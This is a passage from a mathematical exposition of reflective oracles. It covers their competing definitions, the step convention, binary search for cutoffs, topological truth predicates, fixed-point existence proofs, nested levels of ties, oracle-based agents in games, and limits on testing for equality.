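For a machine that always outputs 0 or 1, the new rule is the same as the old one, because Pr(M = 0) = 1 − Pr(M = 1). The machine W never outputs 0, so the new rule never applies to it, and the oracle may always answer 1.

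An oracle can't reveal which machines run forever if those machines have access to the same oracle. Benya Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, explains that a program could ask whether it will run forever, and then run forever exactly when the answer is no. Allowing arbitrary answers about machines that run forever, while requiring definite, correct answers about the rest, isn't enough either. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, reject this option because liar programs always halt, so the freedom to answer arbitrarily about other machines doesn't help with them. The oracle also needs random answers at ties.

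If a machine M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.4, and runs forever with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.6. The gap between 0.3 and 0.6 is as wide as the probability that M runs forever. Published definitions differ in what they allow the oracle to do in this gap.

| Definition | Machines it covers | Where it leaves the answer about M free |
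|---|---|---|
| 2015, as first stated | Those that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1 | It does not cover M |
| 2016 | All | At every p from 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Step convention | All | Only at one cutoff q, which may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 |

The 2016 definition, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, places no condition on how answers in the gap fit together. The oracle could answer 0 at a threshold of 0.4 and 1 at 0.5, as if M were more likely to exceed the higher threshold. The step convention, so named by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, rules this out. It requires a number q with

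Pr(M = 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − Pr(M = 0),

such that the oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q. It may answer at random only when p equals q. If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, the two bounds coincide, q is the true probability that M outputs 1, and all three definitions agree.

Wyeth and colleagues credit the stricter convention to the 2015 paper. That is only partly right, because the conditions stated there don't mention a cutoff. It appears in the appendix, inside the proof that reflective oracles exist, and every oracle that the proof constructs has one. A theorem about all reflective oracles may therefore depend on which definition its author has chosen. (The answers also need care. In *Multibit reflective oracles*, an answer of 1 means that the threshold is the larger number, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

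The cutoff completes the machine's output distribution. In the example, the machine has a 0.3 probability of giving no output. If q = 0.5, the oracle in effect moves 0.2 of this to output 1 and 0.1 to output 0, so each output has probability 0.5. The cutoff depends on both the oracle and the machine's code, so two machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions. A machine that never halts can have any cutoff from 0 to 1.

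In the later papers, each machine also takes an input x, usually the bits of a sequence so far, and queries concern the probability that the next bit is 1. A query then has the form (M, x, p), and each x has its own cutoff. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, multiplies the completed probabilities of successive bits to get the probability of a whole string. Some probability could be lost at every bit without completion, which makes the probabilities of the two possible next bits sum to 1. The result is therefore a proper probability distribution over infinite sequences.

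For machines with three or more possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues use a separate cutoff for each output and require the cutoffs to add up to 1. The 2016 definition is hard to extend this way because it provides no single cutoff for an output.

### Finding the cutoff by binary search

A machine with access to a step oracle can calculate q to any precision. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the oracle at the midpoint, 1/2. If the answer is 1, it keeps the upper half, and if the answer is 0, it keeps the lower half. It then queries the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries determine q to within 1/1024.

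If a midpoint equals q, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search converges to q either way. Suppose q = 1/2. If the first answer is 1, the search moves to the upper half, which has 1/2 as its lower endpoint. Every later midpoint lies above q, so the remaining answers are all 0 and the interval shrinks down to 1/2. If the first answer is 0, the search moves to the lower half, the remaining answers are all 1, and the interval shrinks up to 1/2.

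The search never runs M. It only passes M's code to the oracle, so it makes progress even if M would run forever.

The search can approximate q to any precision, but no machine with the oracle can always tell in finite time whether a halting machine outputs 1 with probability strictly above 1/2. If some machine could, a liar program could run it on its own code and do the opposite. This is prevented because the oracle can answer randomly when the probability equals the cutoff, and those random answers don't reveal that the two are equal.

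Binary search also turns M into a machine N that outputs 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor build N as follows:

1. Start with p = 1/2 and flip a fair coin.
2. On heads, return the oracle's answer to (M, p) and stop.
3. On tails, ask (M, p), use the answer to move p to the next midpoint of the binary search, and flip again.

N runs forever only if the coin never lands heads, which has probability 0, and it needs two flips on average. An example shows why N returns 1 with probability q. If q = 0.4, the search queries the oracle at 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and 13/32, and the answers are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first binary digits of 0.4. N returns the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. It therefore returns 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is the binary expansion of q.

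Under the 2016 definition, the search can approach different limits on different runs. For the machine with a gap from 0.3 to 0.6, suppose the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability at the threshold 1/2 and always answers 0 elsewhere in the gap. If it answers 1 at 1/2, the search moves to the upper half, where every later answer is 0, and approaches 1/2. If it answers 0, the search moves to the lower half and approaches 0.3. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average of the possible limits, here (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4. This still gives a proper distribution, but a machine must average over the oracle's random answers to find the completed probability.

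### Topological truth predicates and the closed graph

Fallenstein's construction of a topological truth predicate, from November 2014, uses the key step of the existence proof for oracles in a simpler setting. The predicate is a function θ that takes two sentences, φ and ψ, and returns a number from 0 to 1. The sentences belong to the language of set theory with a symbol for θ added, so they can refer to θ's values. Fallenstein fixes one model of set theory and lets only θ vary. The extension of a sentence is the set of functions θ that make it true in this model.

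An extension is open if, for each θ in it, there are finitely many values of θ such that θ stays in the extension whenever those values change by a small enough amount, however the other values change. For any fixed m and n, the sentence "θ(m, n) < 1/2" has an open extension, because a value below 1/2 stays below 1/2 after a small enough change. The extension of "θ(m, n) = 1" is not open, because lowering the value at all makes the sentence false.

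Fallenstein calls θ reflective if, for every φ and ψ with disjoint open extensions, θ(φ, ψ) is 0 when φ is true and 1 when ψ is true. When neither is true, the value can be anything from 0 to 1. A value of 1 therefore guarantees only that φ is not true, just as an oracle's answer of 1 guarantees only that the queried probability is at least p.

This gives a full truth predicate for sentences of set theory that don't contain the symbol θ. Changing θ never affects whether such a sentence φ is true, so the extension of φ contains either every function or none, and both of these sets are open. The same holds for "not φ". Therefore θ(not φ, φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false.

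Self-reference brings back the fair coin. The diagonal lemma, applied to two sentences at once, gives sentences φ and ψ for which

φ ↔ θ(φ, ψ) > 1/2 and ψ ↔ θ(φ, ψ) < 1/2.

The extensions of φ and ψ are open and don't overlap. If the value were above 1/2, φ would be true and the value would have to be 0. If it were below 1/2, ψ would be true and the value would have to be 1. So the value is 1/2, and neither sentence is true. A sharper liar sentence, λ, is equivalent to "θ(λ, not λ) = 1". If λ is true, the value should be 0, but λ is true only if the value is 1. If λ is false, the value should be 1, which makes λ true. No value works, but the extension of λ is not open, so the definition does not apply to this pair.

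To prove that a reflective θ exists, let f(θ) be the set of all functions θ′ that give correct values about θ, meaning that θ′(φ, ψ) is 0 if θ makes φ true and 1 if θ makes ψ true. Then θ is reflective exactly when it belongs to f(θ). Most of the conditions of Kakutani's theorem are easy to check. The functions form a compact, convex set for the same reason that coherent assignments do. The set f(θ) is not empty because the two extensions don't overlap, so no pair of sentences requires both 0 and 1. It is convex because each value is either fixed or completely free.

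The proof that the graph is closed uses open extensions where the proof for P used strict inequalities. Suppose θₙ converges to θ, θ′ₙ converges to θ′, and each θ′ₙ gives correct values about θₙ. If θ makes ψ true, then so does θₙ from some n onwards, because the extension of ψ is open. From then on, θ′ₙ(φ, ψ) = 1, so the limit θ′(φ, ψ) is also 1. By the same argument, if θ makes φ true, then θ′(φ, ψ) = 0. Hence θ′ gives correct values about θ.

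The argument fails without openness, as the sharper liar shows. Let θₙ(λ, not λ) be 1 − 1/n. Each θₙ makes λ false, so the correct value for each θ′ₙ is 1, and so is the limit of these values. But in the limit θ(λ, not λ) is exactly 1, which makes λ true, so the correct value is 0.

### The same argument for oracles

For an oracle, the sentences φ and ψ become "M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p" and "M outputs 1 with probability greater than p". They can't both hold, because the two output probabilities add up to at most 1. We still have to show that if either condition holds, it still holds after small changes to the oracle.

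Suppose M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Every run that outputs 1 does so after finitely many steps, so for some t, M outputs 1 within t steps with probability greater than p. M can make only finitely many different queries in t steps. The probability that it outputs 1 within t steps is a polynomial in the answer probabilities of those queries, so it stays above p if the answer probabilities change by a small enough amount. Running M for longer cannot lower the probability of output 1. The same reasoning works for output 0.

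This also explains why the rule for answer 0 had to change for machines that may not halt. The statement "W outputs 1 with probability below 1/2" is true only if the oracle answers 1 to W's query with probability exactly 1. If that probability were 0.999, W would eventually receive a 0 and output 1. A small change in the probability can therefore make the statement false, and a rule based on it leads to a contradiction.

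With these open conditions, Kakutani's theorem yields an oracle of the 2016 kind. This proof also assumes less than the one for θ, because machines don't require the strongly inaccessible cardinal that Fallenstein's setting for θ assumes. Such a cardinal is an infinite size whose existence can't be proved from the usual axioms of set theory.

The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues gives a cutoff as well. Its points are pairs of functions: query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p), and eval(M), the cutoff for M. It treats a partly completed run as a machine in its own right, so that each machine becomes another machine after one step. At a fixed point, eval obeys these rules:

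- If M halts with output 0 or 1, eval(M) is that output.
- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin, eval(M) is the average of the values for the two possible next machines, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M calls the oracle, eval(M) is the average of the values for the machines that follow each answer, weighted by query.

The function query must be 1 when eval(M) > p and 0 when eval(M) < p. If we follow the rules for t steps, eval(M) is the probability that M has output 1 plus a contribution from runs that have not yet produced an output. So eval(M) is at least the probability of output 1 within t steps and at most one minus the probability of output 0 within t steps. As t grows, these converge to the two bounds on q.

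A machine that stays in the same state forever gives the equation eval(M) = eval(M), or x = x, which every number solves. The oracle is therefore free to choose how to complete such a machine, and the truth-teller in its simplest form gives the same equation. The closed graph is easy to check because each rule for eval is an equation that carries over to limits, and the conditions on query use strict inequalities to compare eval(M) with p.

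### Fixing some answers in advance

The proof allows us to choose part of the oracle beforehand. Call an oracle reflective on a set R of threshold queries if it obeys the two rules for every query in R. Theorem 2.1 of the 2015 paper has two parts:

1. There is a reflective oracle.
2. For any oracle O and any set R of threshold queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and has the same answer probabilities as O for every query outside R.

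Part 1 is the case of part 2 where R is the set of all threshold queries. To prove part 2, we hold the answer probabilities outside R constant and apply Kakutani's theorem to the rest. The graph stays closed with these answers fixed, because a constant value equals its own limit. Fallenstein and colleagues fix answers in this way to find an oracle for any chosen Nash equilibrium of a game.

The theorem allows the fixed answers to be wrong. Take the truth-teller T with p = 1/2 and fix the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (T, 1/2) at 0.2. Part 2 gives an oracle that is right about every other query. For example, it answers 1 to (T, 0.1) and 0 to (T, 0.3). But T outputs 1 with probability 0.2, so the oracle should always answer 0 to (T, 1/2), and it answers 1 one time in five. If we fix the probability at 0, 1/2 or 1 instead, the fixed answer also obeys the rules. T makes only this one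 query, so the oracle's other answers cannot change T's output. Each of the three solutions for the truth-teller therefore has an oracle that is reflective on all queries.

We can write infinitely many truth-tellers that differ only in unused code, and choose 0 or 1 for each separately. There are therefore at least as many reflective oracles as infinite bit sequences, which means there are uncountably many.

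Wyeth and colleagues show that if a set of machines calls the oracle only about machines in the same set, and an oracle already obeys the rules for these machines, then some fully reflective oracle gives the same answers about them. A single machine that never halts and never calls the oracle is such a set, and we can choose its cutoff for each input freely. If we set the cutoffs to the next-bit probabilities of any given distribution over infinite bit sequences, we get a reflective oracle from which binary search recovers that distribution. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many machines.

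## How levels arise when one asks about a tie

The definition of a reflective oracle does not prescribe an answer at a tie, but the oracle still answers 1 with a definite probability, which a machine can query. Suppose the query (M, p) ties, and let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Let M₁ be the machine that makes this query once and returns the answer. M₁ always halts and outputs 1 with probability r, so the query (M₁, s) tests whether r is greater than s. Making such a query is called zooming in.

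Suppose an oracle answers 1 to (C, 1/2), where C is the fair coin, with probability r = 0.7. Queries about C at other thresholds don't reveal r, because their answers depend only on C's probability of 1/2, but queries about M₁, which returns the answer to (C, 1/2), do. The oracle answers 1 to (M₁, 0.6) and 0 to (M₁, 0.8). The query (M₁, 0.7) is another tie, with its own answer probability r₂. A machine M₂ that returns the answer to (M₁, 0.7) lets us ask about r₂, and so on. For the coin, the definition doesn't link r₂ to r. The series ends only if one of the answer probabilities is irrational, because thresholds are rational and can't equal it.

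### Machines that determine the answer probability

For the coin, r is an arbitrary feature of the oracle. A machine that uses the oracle's answer can allow only one value of r. Let M make the query (M, p) about itself. If it receives 1, it outputs 1 with probability a, and if it receives 0, it outputs 1 with probability b, where a < p < b. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability

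ax + b(1 − x).

If this is above p, the oracle must always answer 1. M then outputs 1 with probability a, which is below p, a contradiction. If it is below p, the oracle must always answer 0, and M outputs 1 with probability b, which is above p, also a contradiction. So the expression equals p, and solving for x gives

r = (b − p)/(b − a).

The liar L is the case a = 0, b = 1 and p = 1/2, which gives r = 1/2. If b is 3/4 instead, M outputs 0 when the oracle returns 1, and outputs 1 with probability 3/4 when the oracle returns 0. The formula then gives r = (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Both L and this M output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so queries about them at any threshold other than 1/2 get the same answers. They can be distinguished by asking about the machines that return O(L, 1/2) and O(M, 1/2). At threshold 0.4, the query about the first machine gets the answer 1, while the query about the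 second, M₁, gets the answer 0.

A machine can also make r irrational. Let K make the query (K, 1/2) twice, and output 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then K outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², since the calls are independent. By the same argument as before, 1 − x² must be 1/2, so x is 1/√2, about 0.707. Binary search can approximate x to any precision, but no threshold equals it, so the search never produces a second tie.

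### A liar on two levels

In the examples so far, the answer at the first tie is determined and any later tie is free. A machine can also determine the answer at a later tie, if its output depends on that answer. Let N be a machine that does the following:

- with probability 3/4, it returns 1 − O(N, 1/2);
- with probability 1/4, it returns 1 − O(M₁, 1/2), where M₁ now returns O(N, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (N, 1/2), and y the probability that it answers 1 to (M₁, 1/2). Then M₁ outputs 1 with probability x, and N outputs 1 with probability ¾(1 − x) + ¼(1 − y).

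Suppose x is above 1/2. Then M₁ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so y = 1. N therefore outputs 1 with probability ¾(1 − x), which is below 3/8, so the oracle must always answer 0 to (N, 1/2). This makes x = 0, a contradiction. Now suppose x is below 1/2. Then y = 0, and N outputs 1 with probability above 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. This makes x = 1, also a contradiction. So x = 1/2.

The answer to (N, 1/2) is therefore random. This is possible only at a tie, so N outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Substituting x = 1/2 into the formula gives 3/8 + ¼(1 − y) = 1/2, so y is also 1/2. For the ordinary liar L, the oracle could have answered the second query in any way.

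The second answer need not be a fair coin flip. If we replace the query (N, 1/2) by (N, 0.55) throughout but leave the threshold for M₁ at 1/2, any x above or below 1/2 still leads to a contradiction, because 0.55 lies between 3/8 and 5/8. So x is still 1/2, but N must now output 1 with probability 0.55, which requires y = 0.3. As the threshold for N rises from 3/8 to 5/8, the second answer probability, y, falls from 1 to 0, while the first, x, stays at 1/2.

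A single machine, M₀, can determine infinitely many levels. It flips a fair coin until it gets heads, counts the tails to get a number k, and returns 1 − O(Mₖ, 1/2). Each later machine Mₖ₊₁ returns the oracle's answer to the query (Mₖ, 1/2). Suppose some of the answer probabilities for these queries differ from 1/2. If the first of them were above 1/2, all later ones would be 1, and M₀ would output 1 with probability below 1/2. If it were below 1/2, all later ones would be 0, and M₀ would output 1 with probability above 1/2. The rules for the query (M₀, 1/2) exclude both cases, so every answer probability is 1/2. All these levels belong to a single oracle, and M₀ can query it about any of them, including those built on queries about its own output.

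### The answer as a magnified difference

To see why a tie has further levels inside it, we can replace the oracle's sharp jump at the threshold with a steep ramp. For a large number n, let a smoothed oracle answer 1 to (M, p) with probability

1/2 + n(q − p),

where q is the probability that M outputs 1. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, use 0 or 1 instead. This oracle makes mistakes when q is within 1/(2n) of p. Its answers vary continuously, so an infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem gives a consistent set of them for each n. If the answers for larger and larger n converge, their limit is a reflective oracle: whenever q stays above p in the limit, n(q − p) grows without bound and the answer becomes 1, and the same reasoning gives 0 when q stays below p.

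For the machine M with r = 1/3, we can solve the equations exactly. With a smoothed oracle, M outputs 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/(6n + 8), slightly below the threshold. The table also gives the answer probability for (M, 1/2) and for the next query, (M₁, 1/3).

| n | M outputs 1 | Answer 1 to (M, 1/2) | Answer 1 to (M₁, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4853 | 0.3529 | 0.6961 |
| 100 | 0.4984 | 0.3355 | 0.7193 |
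| 1000 | 0.4998 | 0.3336 | 0.7219 |
| limit | 1/2 | 1/3 | 13/18 |

For large n, M's probability is close to

1/2 − (1/6)(1/n) + (2/9)(1/n²).

The first answer probability comes from multiplying the difference from 1/2 by n, which turns −1/(6n) into −1/6 and gives 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. The second comes from multiplying the remaining difference by n again, which isolates the coefficient of 1/n² and gives 1/2 + 2/9 = 13/18. In the limit, all of these differences vanish and M's probability is exactly 1/2, but the answer probabilities still reflect how large the differences were relative to 1/n and 1/n².

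The value 13/18 comes from the shape of the ramp. If the ramp starts at the threshold instead of being centred on it, so that the formula is n(q − p), the first answer probability still tends to 1/3, but the second tends to 0. Both limits are reflective oracles. M's output depends on the first answer, so M determines that answer but not the second. In the version of N with threshold 0.55 and the centred ramp, N's probability differs from 0.55 by about 0.2/n², which is too small to affect the first answer in the limit and affects only the second.

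### Agents that choose by asking the oracle

Ties of this kind occur whenever two agents must keep each other guessing. Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that chooses between actions 0 and 1 with a single query. Let V(a) be a program that simulates the agent's world, with action a in place of the agent's actual choice, and returns the agent's utility, a number from 0 to 1. The world may contain other agents of the same kind. A machine E runs V(1) and V(0) and outputs 1 with probability

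(V(1) − V(0) + 1)/2.

The machine E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below 1/2 if action 0 does. The agent is the machine A that returns O(E, 1/2). If one action is better, one of the oracle's two rules ensures that A takes it. If both are equally good, the query is a tie, and A may choose at random without losing expected utility. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that A maximizes expected utility exactly when the oracle satisfies the rules for the query (E, 1/2). With more than two actions, A compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

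A could not estimate the utilities by running the simulation many times, because two such agents would simulate each other forever. With the oracle, E still runs the other agent's program, but that program consists of one query, which returns immediately.

Suppose several such agents play a game in which each has two actions, and let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. Each agent's E runs a simulation in which the other agents make their own queries. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the numbers sᵢ form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys the rules for all the agents' queries. The oracle's random answers make the agents' mixed strategies possible, so the agents don't need another source of randomness.

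Consider Matching Pennies with unequal prizes. The first player gets 1 if both coins show heads, 1/2 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise. The second gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Let action 1 be heads. Heads is worth s₂ to the first player and tails is worth (1 − s₂)/2, so

E₁ outputs 1 with probability ¼ + ¾s₂.

Heads is worth 1 − s₁ to the second player and tails is worth s₁, so

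E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁.

If the first player always chose heads, E₂ would output 0, the second player would always choose tails, and E₁ would output 1 with probability 1/4. The first player would then have to choose tails. If the first player always chose tails, the second would always choose heads, and the first would have to choose heads. So the first player's choice is random, the query (E₁, 1/2) ties, and s₂ = 1/3. The second player's choice is therefore also random, the query (E₂, 1/2) ties, and s₁ = 1/2.

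Queries about E₂ show that its probability is 1/2, so the second player is indifferent between heads and tails. To find out how often that player chooses heads, we have to ask about A₂, the machine that returns O(E₂, 1/2). The oracle answers 1 to (A₂, 0.3) and 0 to (A₂, 0.4), and further queries narrow the value down to 1/3.

A third agent who is only a spectator can use the same information to choose between a sure 0.4 and a ticket that pays 1 if the second player chooses heads. Its query compares s₂, which is 1/3, with 0.4, so it takes the sure 0.4. If the sure payment were 1/3, its query would tie too, and it would be indifferent.

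To compare its own actions, each of the two players also needs the answer probability at the other's tie. These questions form a loop, which a hierarchy of oracles does not allow, but a single reflective oracle answers both.

The oracle also determines which equilibrium the agents play. If two players each get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, then E₁ outputs 1 with probability s₂ and E₂ outputs 1 with probability s₁. This is the truth-teller at threshold 1/2 split between two machines, and it has the same three solutions: both always choose heads, both always choose tails, or both choose each with probability 1/2. When asked about this in the comments on topological truth predicates, Benya_Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle". Fallenstein also granted in that reply that such agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better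 by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither defected.

The agents defect because E evaluates an action by replacing the agent's own action and leaving the other agents' behavior as it is. This doesn't account for the possibility that an identical opponent will choose the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and may cooperate.

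### From queries back to games

The connection also runs in the other direction. Fallenstein and colleagues take a finite set of queries and construct a game whose Nash equilibria supply correct answers to all of them. The machines in the set must query the oracle only about pairs in the set, and there must be a limit on how many queries each makes. The liar L satisfies both conditions, and its game has three players:

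- The main player's probability of choosing 1 is the answer probability for (L, 1/2). It gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the copy player chooses 0, and nothing otherwise.
- The copy player gets 1 if its choice matches the third player's.
- The third player gets 1 if its choice matches the main player's and the copy player's does not.

The copy has to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. If it chose 1 more often, the third player would do best by always choosing 0. The copy would then also do best by always choosing 0, which contradicts the assumption. The opposite case fails in the same way. The main player therefore compares 1/2 with the probability that L outputs 1, which is the comparison the oracle has to make. At equilibrium, all the main player's choices are fair coin flips.

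The copy is necessary because the main player's payoff must depend on the probability of its choice, not on the choice it happens to make. More copies provide independent answers for machines that query the oracle several times. A set of n queries whose machines make at most B calls each requires n(2B + 1) players. The two-level liar N has two queries and one call per run, so its game has six players.

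For such finite sets, any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria also finds suitable answer probabilities. This method does not work for the machine with infinitely many levels, because that machine can make infinitely many different queries.

### Why no machine can test for equality

Repeated queries let a machine detect some ties, but not all. If a machine M always halts with 0 or 1 and the oracle gives two different answers to the same query about M, the query must be a tie. A machine can also detect any inequality. To find out whether M's probability differs from 1/2, it asks about the thresholds 1/2 + 1/k and 1/2 − 1/k for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. An answer of 1 at the upper threshold or 0 at the lower one shows that the probability is not 1/2. If the probability does differ from 1/2, the search finds this after finitely many queries. But if there is a tie and the oracle always answers it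 the same way, repeating the query doesn't reveal the tie, and the search for an inequality never ends.

No machine that uses O can take the code of any machine that always halts with 0 or 1 and correctly report whether it outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Suppose that a machine D could. We may assume that D always halts, whatever code it receives, because binary search with coin flips can extend D to a machine that always halts without changing any of its correct reports, as SamEisenstat showed in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017).

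Now let Z run D on Z's own code. If D reports "equal", Z returns 1. If D reports "unequal", Z returns 1 − O(Z, 1/2). There are three cases:

- If Z outputs 1 with probability 1/2, D reports "equal", so Z always returns 1.
- If the probability is above 1/2, D reports "unequal" and the oracle answers 1, so Z always returns 0.
- If the probability is below 1/2, D reports "unequal" and the oracle answers 0, so Z always returns 1.

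Each case leads to a contradiction, so D does not exist. Allowing D to make random errors doesn't help much. If D were right about every such machine with probability above 1/2, the first case would still give Z a probability above 1/2, the second would give it a probability below 1/2, and the third would still give it probability 1. So for every test of equality, there is some machine that the test judges correctly with probability at most 1/2.

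If a reflective oracle answered randomly at every tie with threshold 1/2, a machine could repeat a query to look for two different answers while also searching for an inequality. One of the two searches would succeed with probability 1, so the machine could test for equality, which is impossible. Every reflective oracle must therefore always answer 0 or always answer 1 at some tie with threshold 1/2, though it must still answer randomly at the liar's tie.

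SamEisenstat's main result expresses the same limit in terms of continuity. With a reflective oracle O, one machine can list all the functions from natural numbers to probabilities that O can compute, where computing a probability means outputting 1 with that probability. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument usually shows that such a list is incomplete, because changing the nth value of the nth function, for every n, gives a function that is not on the list. But suppose the change is made by a computable function h from probabilities to probabilities. The new function is then computable too, so it is on the list, say at place i. Its value x at i must equal h(x), so h leaves x unchanged.

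Every function from probabilities to probabilities that a machine can compute with O therefore has a fixed point. The function that sends x to 1 − x has one at 1/2. The function that sends every number up to 1/2 to 1 and every larger number to 0 has none, so no machine can compute it with O. If the oracle could also test for equality, a machine could compute this function by returning 1 when the answer is "equal" and the opposite of the oracle's answer otherwise, as Z does.

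SamEisenstat uses the argument to derive Brouwer's theorem from the existence of reflective oracles, but admits that this is circular because the existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem. *The Countable Reals* (2024) obtains a related result in constructive mathematics, where one may not assume that every statement is true or false. It starts from a sequence of real numbers, discovered by Joseph Miller, which contains every number from 0 to 1 that a machine can compute uniformly from descriptions of the sequence. It uses this sequence to build a mathematical universe in which a list can contain all the real numbers. The same diagonal argument proves Brouwer's theorem there too.

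### Finite and exact magnification

A machine can magnify a probability's difference from 1/2 by any finite factor without leaving its level. As Kusum notes, if a machine can use O to calculate a probability to any precision, some machine halts with probability 1 and outputs 1 with exactly that probability. For example, a machine can find M's probability q by binary search and output 1 with probability 1/2 + 1000(q − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1. This turns a q of 0.5001 into 0.6 but leaves a q of exactly 1/2 unchanged, because any finite multiple of zero is zero.

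Giving Z an approximate test shows how this avoids the paradox. The test reports "equal" with probability 1 when q is 1/2, and this probability falls linearly to 0 as q moves 1/1000 away in either direction. This test is continuous, so a machine can carry it out. Z can't have a probability of 1/2 or below, since it would then always return 1. Above 1/2, the oracle's answer is 1, so Z returns 1 only when the test reports "equal". Z's probability must therefore equal the probability that the test reports "equal", which happens only at about 0.5005. A more precise test brings Z's probability closer to 1/2, but never exactly to 1/2.

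Deciding whether M's probability is exactly 1/2 requires the next level of the ordinary hierarchy. The search for a difference from 1/2 halts if there is one and otherwise runs forever, even when some of the oracle's answers along the way are random. The Turing jump of O decides whether machines that use O halt, so it can decide whether the probability equals 1/2 for every machine that uses O and always halts.

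SamEisenstat's proof relies on being able to build a reflective oracle on top of any given oracle. If one is built on top of the jump of O, its machines can tell which of O's queries are ties. These machines can also query the new oracle about themselves, so the argument with Z shows that they cannot test their own probabilities for equality. There are therefore two kinds of level. A reflective oracle can answer queries about its own answer probabilities however many times we zoom in, but deciding which of its queries are ties always requires a stronger oracle.

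### Infinitesimal differences in the probability predicate

For the probability predicate, the counterpart of r is the probability that the system assigns to a sentence such as "P(⌜φ⌝) > p" when P(φ) is exactly p. In the models where G is true, P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. These infinitesimal differences remain in the models, whereas differences such as 1/(6n) in the smoothed oracle shrink to zero as n grows.

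In the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a coauthor of the draft describes the consequence as an infinitesimal surplus and an infinitesimal gap. The system asserts slightly too many strict inequalities about P and slightly too few of the form "at least", but the two errors don't contradict each other. The coauthor would have preferred exact statements but considered this a minor drawback, remarking that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either.

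The predicate constrains its answers less than an oracle does, because nothing makes them independent. We can imitate the machine M with r = 1/3 by fixing the probability of the continuum hypothesis at 3/4 and using the hypothesis in place of the coin. Let U be the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2", where φ is equivalent to "the continuum hypothesis is true and U is false". If P(φ) were above 1/2, U would have probability 1, and φ would have probability 0. If P(φ) were below 1/2, U would have probability 0, and φ would have probability 3/4. So P(φ) = 1/2.

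The hypothesis is therefore true and U false in half of all draws. Since the hypothesis is true in three quarters of draws, both are true in one quarter. In the remaining quarter, the hypothesis is false, so φ is false whether or not U is true. This argument allows U to have any probability from 1/4 to 1/2. If U were independent of the hypothesis, U would have probability 1/3, as it does for the oracle, whose answers are by definition independent of the machine's coin flips.

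Independence also matters for games. Another comment under the 2013 post sketches a general agent that uses P to calculate the expected utility of each action and takes the best one. It includes the conjecture that several such agents would play a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, each player needs only the probabilities of the other's actions, but with three players, a player's expected utility can also depend on whether the other two tend to act alike. Coherence does not rule out such a correlation. A Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomize independently, so the conjecture needs a further argument for three or more players.

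The language of the predicate can also compare one infinitesimal difference with another. The sentence H, equivalent to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1", provides a unit, ε = 1 − P(⌜H⌝). The system assigns probability 1 to ε being positive, and to its being below each ordinary positive fraction. We can then ask whether P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2 by more than ε. The outer reflection principle doesn't settle this. Any finite number of its requirements only place P(⌜G⌝) in some ordinary interval around 1/2 and P(⌜H⌝) in some ordinary interval around 1, so the difference could be larger or smaller than ε. By the compactness theorem, which states that a theory has a model if each finite part of it does, all the requirements together are compatible with either answer.

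The same goes for ε², which is smaller than every ordinary fraction of ε, and for ε³ and so on. We can also use these quantities in the thresholds. Let B be equivalent to "P(⌜B⌝) < 1/2 − ε". If P(B) were below 1/2, some ordinary fraction would lie between P(B) and 1/2, and the system would be certain that P(⌜B⌝) is below that fraction and hence below 1/2 − ε. It would then be certain of B. If P(B) were above 1/2, the system would be certain that B is false. So P(B) = 1/2, the same as P(G), and replacing ε by ε² or ε³ gives 1/2 again.

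Seen from outside, all these sentences have the same probability, although their thresholds differ in every model in which ε is a positive infinitesimal. The sentence "P(⌜B⌝) < 1/2" is true whenever B is true, and also in any model that places P(⌜B⌝) between 1/2 − ε and 1/2. Its probability is therefore 1/2 plus the probability of drawing such a model. If that total is a rational number c, we can repeat the step by asking whether the sentence's probability is below c.

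## Why the system is right about itself but cannot assert it

An assignment P that obeys the outer reflection principle assigns probability 1 to every true statement that places P's probability for a sentence in an open interval. P can still assign probability 0 to the principle itself, which is the general claim that P is right about its own probabilities in this way.

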